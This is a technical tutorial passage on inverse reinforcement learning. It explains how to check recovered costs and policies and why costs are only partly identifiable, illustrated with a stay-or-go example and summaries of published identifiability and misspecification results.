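For two responses to the same prompt, V(prompt) cancels, so the difference in their costs depends only on their log-probabilities. Direct preference optimisation measures these relative to a fixed reference model and multiplies them by a scale factor. It then trains the model so that the responses people preferred have lower implied costs. Like IQ-Learn, it has no separate cost model and no inner reinforcement learning problem. But its data include responses people rejected, so it doesn't reduce to cloning even without a penalty on the cost.

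## Checking the recovered policy and cost

In a finished run, the optimiser may have stopped too early, the policy may not behave like the expert, or the cost may not explain the expert's behaviour. It is best to check for these problems in that order, because stopping too early can cause the other two. Someone who only wants a policy can skip the last check.

### Has the optimisation finished?

If we know the expert's occupancy measure exactly, we also know the primal optimum, −H̄(ρ_E). The duality gap is this value minus g(c). Since g(c) is also the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, the gap equals

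Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) log( π_E(a | s) / π_c(a | s) ),

where π_E is the expert's policy and π_c is the optimal policy for the cost c. In the stay-or-go example, the gap falls from 0.542 at zero cost to 0.003 after three updates, although the cost itself takes longer to settle.

The calculation needs the true dual value. An unfinished inner step gives a Lagrangian above g(c), which makes the gap look too small. With a known model, the soft values provide a safe bound. Run one more sweep and let δ be the largest increase in any V(s). Raising every soft value by δ/(1 − γ) then satisfies all the constraints of the joint convex program, so

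g(c) ≥ −Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a) − δ/(1 − γ).

At the optimal cost in the example, five sweeps from zero give V = 0.683, and a sixth adds 0.005. The dual value is therefore at least −1.30, compared with the exact −1.26.

With a penalty on the cost, any policy gives an upper bound on the optimum and any cost gives a lower bound. For the expert who never stays, with the quadratic penalty at k = 0.1, a staying cost of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.48, and its optimal policy gives an upper bound of 0.38. At the optimal staying cost of 1.83, both bounds are −0.34.

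With only samples, the expert's policy and its entropy are unknown. One can still estimate the gap from the difference in discounted log-likelihood between a cloned policy and the recovered one on held-out demonstrations. This tends to understate the gap because the cloned policy is also imperfect. Another check is to freeze the cost and continue training the policy. If the policy's entropy minus cost still improves, the inner step was unfinished, but a lack of improvement is inconclusive because the learning algorithm may be stuck.

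### Does the policy match held-out demonstrations?

The second check compares the learner's occupancies or feature expectations with those of held-out demonstrations, allowing for sampling error. In the example, the expert's discounted number of stays has a standard deviation of 1.18 per episode, so the average over 100 held-out episodes has a standard error of about 0.12. A learner that stays 52% of the time exceeds the expert by only 0.068 discounted stays per episode. That difference would reach two standard errors with about 1,200 episodes. With many features, some will differ noticeably by chance even if the policies are identical.

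If there are too many states to count, one can train a new classifier to separate the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, then test it on held-out pairs. With equal numbers of each and discounted sampling, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. The discriminator used in training is less suitable because the learner has already adapted to it.

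The agent that tosses a coin once and then always stays or always goes has the same occupancies as the expert, so neither comparison would detect it, but comparing episode lengths would.

### Can a new policy learn from the frozen cost?

The third check is to freeze the cost, discard the policy and train a new one from scratch. The new policy should match the demonstrations as well as the old one did, but the published retraining scores described earlier were often lower.

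Retraining should use the same discount factor and entropy weight as the original run. With a cost of 0.624 for staying and 0 for going, an agent retrained without an entropy bonus would never stay, even though the cost is exactly right. A poor result can also come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, so it helps to test that algorithm on a hand-written cost for the same task.

Passing this test in the original environment is fairly weak evidence about the cost. The cost −log π(a | s) passes it for any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, including a cloned one. Retraining under changed dynamics is more demanding. Suppose "go" now fails half the time and leaves the agent in A. The soft value becomes

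V = log( exp(−c(stay) + 0.9V) + exp(−c(go) + 0.45V) ),

and the agent stays with probability exp(−c(stay) − 0.1V). Every pair of costs with 0.624 + 0.1k for staying and k for going was optimal in the original problem. Here are three of them:

| k | Cost of staying | Cost of going | Chance of staying, original | Chance of staying, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.124 | −5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 0.624 | 0 | 50% | 48% |
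| 5 | 1.124 | 5 | 50% | 66% |

All three pairs pass every check in the original environment, yet they lead to different behaviour in the new one. With other values of k, the probability of staying can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Someone with no demonstrations from the new environment can still retrain on several equivalent costs and see how much the predictions differ.

### Flat directions of the dual function

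The constant k adds 0.1k to the cost of each stay and k to the cost of each go. Every valid occupancy measure satisfies 0.1ρ(A,stay) + ρ(A,go) = 1, so every policy's total cost, including the expert's, rises by exactly k. The expert's increase cancels the increase for the other policies in the dual function, so the function's value does not depend on k.

The same happens in every decision process. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the costs consistent with a policy are exactly

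c(s,a) = −log π(a | s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′) − v(s),

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the soft value. It is the one number per state that the expert's choice probabilities leave undetermined.

The terms in v are potential shaping, and they depend on the transition probabilities. In the example, the shaping adds k to an action that ends the episode and 0.1k to an action that returns to A. Once "go" fails half the time, the shaping should add 0.55k to going, but the frozen cost still adds k, and the extra 0.45k acts as a real penalty on going.

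Attaching costs to transitions would avoid this particular error. If a successful "go" cost k and a failed one cost 0.1k, the agent would stay 48% of the time whatever the value of k. But the original data contain no failed attempts to go, so they provide no evidence of what a failed attempt costs.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this for rewards that can depend on the next state. They measure the distance between two rewards by removing the parts that never affect the ranking of policies, scaling what remains to length 1 and halving the length of the difference. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. After any change to the transition probabilities, however small, rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can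 be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

The example has this reversal too. After the change, always going costs 1.818k and always staying costs 6.24 + k, so going has the lower cost only when k is below 7.6.

### What identifies the cost

A second environment or discount factor can settle the question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing two agents with the same reward is enough to recover it up to a constant, provided their decision processes differ in the right way. In the example, an expert with discount factor γ who stays with probability p must have costs satisfying

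c(stay) − (1 − γ) c(go) = −log p + (1 − γ) log(1 − p).

Each discount factor gives a different equation, and two equations determine both costs. The zero cost after the episode ends fixes the constant. A second expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would stay 41% of the time if k = 0 and 94% if k = 5.

Two environments are not always enough to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. For instance, if the second environment raises the discount factor to 0.95 but each stay ends the episode 5.3% of the time, the equation is unchanged because 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.9, and the second environment adds no information.

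Environments that differ only slightly identify the cost in theory, but in practice small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered cost. Suppose k = 0 and the first expert's policy is known exactly. An error of one percentage point in the second expert's chance of staying changes the recovered cost of going by about 0.08 if the second discount factor is 0.5, and by about 2.2 if it is 0.89. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recommend checking the singular values of the linear system to detect this sensitivity.

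The discount factors also have to be right. For every pair of discount factors tried in a toy domain with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* found a reward that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. So a perfect fit to two experts is not evidence that the assumed discount factors are correct, though a third expert could provide some evidence.

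A deadline can replace a second environment, because an agent plans less far ahead as the deadline approaches. On the last permitted step of the stay-or-go example, only immediate costs matter, so the expert would stay 35% of the time if k = 0 and 98% if k = 5. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies such problems with deterministic transitions and a maximum-entropy expert. If every state-action pair can be reached from every other, a long enough deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

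An agent forced to alternate between two rooms fails this condition. Raising every cost in the first room by 1 and lowering every cost in the second by 1/γ leaves its behaviour unchanged. An action that lets the agent stay in place would fix the problem, so Kim, Shiragur and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists studying mice in a maze let the mice stand still. Their test for the condition takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between state-action pairs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extend the result to random transitions, with a stronger condition on how much the agent's actions can affect which states it visits. Both results require estimating a separate policy for each time step, which takes many episodes.

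Outside information, such as the known cost of an anchor action, also resolves the ambiguity in the recovered cost. Kang and colleagues credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with this identification result. Gleave and Toyer mention asking people to compare outcomes directly, which avoids the ambiguity but takes more of those people's time.

### Reporting every cost that fits

If nothing identifies the cost, one can report the whole set of costs that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues define this set with the tolerances for imperfect demonstrators described earlier. In terms of costs, c belongs to the set if there are numbers v(s) such that

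v(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′) for every s and a, and

Σₛ,ₐ ρₖ(s,a) c(s,a) − Σₛ p₀(s) v(s) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where ρₖ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and εₖ is the tolerance for its mistakes. The first condition makes Σ p₀(s)v(s) a lower bound on the total cost of any policy. The second limits the demonstrator's own duality gap, in the ordinary planning problem without entropy. Both are linear, so a linear program can test whether a cost belongs to the set.

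In the example, let the two costs be non-negative and sum to 1, and allow the original expert a tolerance of 0.2. The cost of staying can then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.29. Adding an optimal demonstrator who always goes raises the lower limit to 0.09. In the new environment, where "go" fails half the time, always going is best if staying costs more than 0.15, and always staying is best if it costs less. The range from 0.09 to 0.29 includes values on both sides of 0.15, so the data do not determine which policy is best there.

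More demonstrators can narrow the set of candidate rewards even if they are all poor. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this set approaches the set for a truly optimal expert if every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's constraint. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 useful portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best total under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

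One approach chooses the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse. It was also used to train a language model on arithmetic tasks, with five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The learned model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

These tests favour their method, because most demonstrators make the same mistakes and maximum entropy treats frequent choices as good ones. If the tolerances are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose tolerances and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

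### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of this assumes that the model of how the expert chooses actions is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong the recovered reward can be when it is not.

A wrong entropy weight only rescales the costs, so it does not change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate show that this is the only misspecification under which maximum causal entropy is guaranteed to recover the exact ranking.

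The choice model from Bayesian inference is more robust to misspecification if we only need the right optimal policies. It works for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. A maximum causal entropy expert may not take the optimal actions most often. After the first update of dual ascent, for example, the learner stayed 56% of the time although staying had a cost of 0.490 and going had a cost of zero. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any misspecification.

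A small error in the assumed discount factor can be serious. Suppose the true costs are 10.624 for staying and 100 for going, so the expert stays half the time at γ = 0.9. An analyst who knows the cost of going but assumes γ = 0.91 would recover a staying cost of 9.631. At the true discount factor, staying forever would then appear to cost less than going at once (96.3 against 100), although it actually costs more (106.2). Retraining with γ = 0.91 would hide the error by reproducing the expert's behaviour, but retraining with γ = 0.9 would give a policy that stays 98% of the time.

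Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can make the recovered reward far from correct, however small the error is. The example needed a cost of 100 for going, even though the total costs of going at once and staying forever differed by only 6.2. Restricting the costs to a smaller class can exclude such cases, but the true cost has to be in that class.

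They also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can completely change the ranking. In the example, where going has zero cost, the cost of staying is slightly positive for an expert who stays 83% of the time and slightly negative for one who stays 84% of the time. The ranking reverses, but in either case always staying and always going differ in total cost by only about 0.09. This result is less worrying than the one about discount factors, because the distance measure ignores the overall size of the costs.

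Models of human behaviour are likely to be misspecified. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically instead of exponentially, and that they are often sensitive to risk. Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward does not easily solve this, because a preference for jointly simple explanations cannot separate the two, as shown in a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite. A more practical precaution is to repeat the recovery with several plausible discount factors and transition models, and to rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

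### Common failures

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some costs grow without bound | An action is missing from the data, or no policy can match the estimated occupancies | Penalise large costs or allow a small mismatch |
| The dual value falls | The step size is too large, or the policy is not optimal for the current cost and the reported value is not the dual value | Reduce the step size, or solve the inner problem more fully and recompute |
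| The discriminator's output is near 1 for everything the learner does | The discriminator separates learner and expert almost perfectly, so the cost is nearly flat | Train the discriminator less, regularise it, or start from a cloned policy |
| The policy imitates well, but a new policy cannot learn from its cost | The cost only corrected the latest policy, or retraining used a different entropy weight or discount factor | Match the training settings, then use a method that keeps a running cost, or compute a cost from the final policy's soft values |
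| Retraining works until the environment changes | The data do not identify the cost, or the assumed dynamics or discount factor were wrong | Observe the expert in a second environment, fix a known cost, or report the range of predictions |
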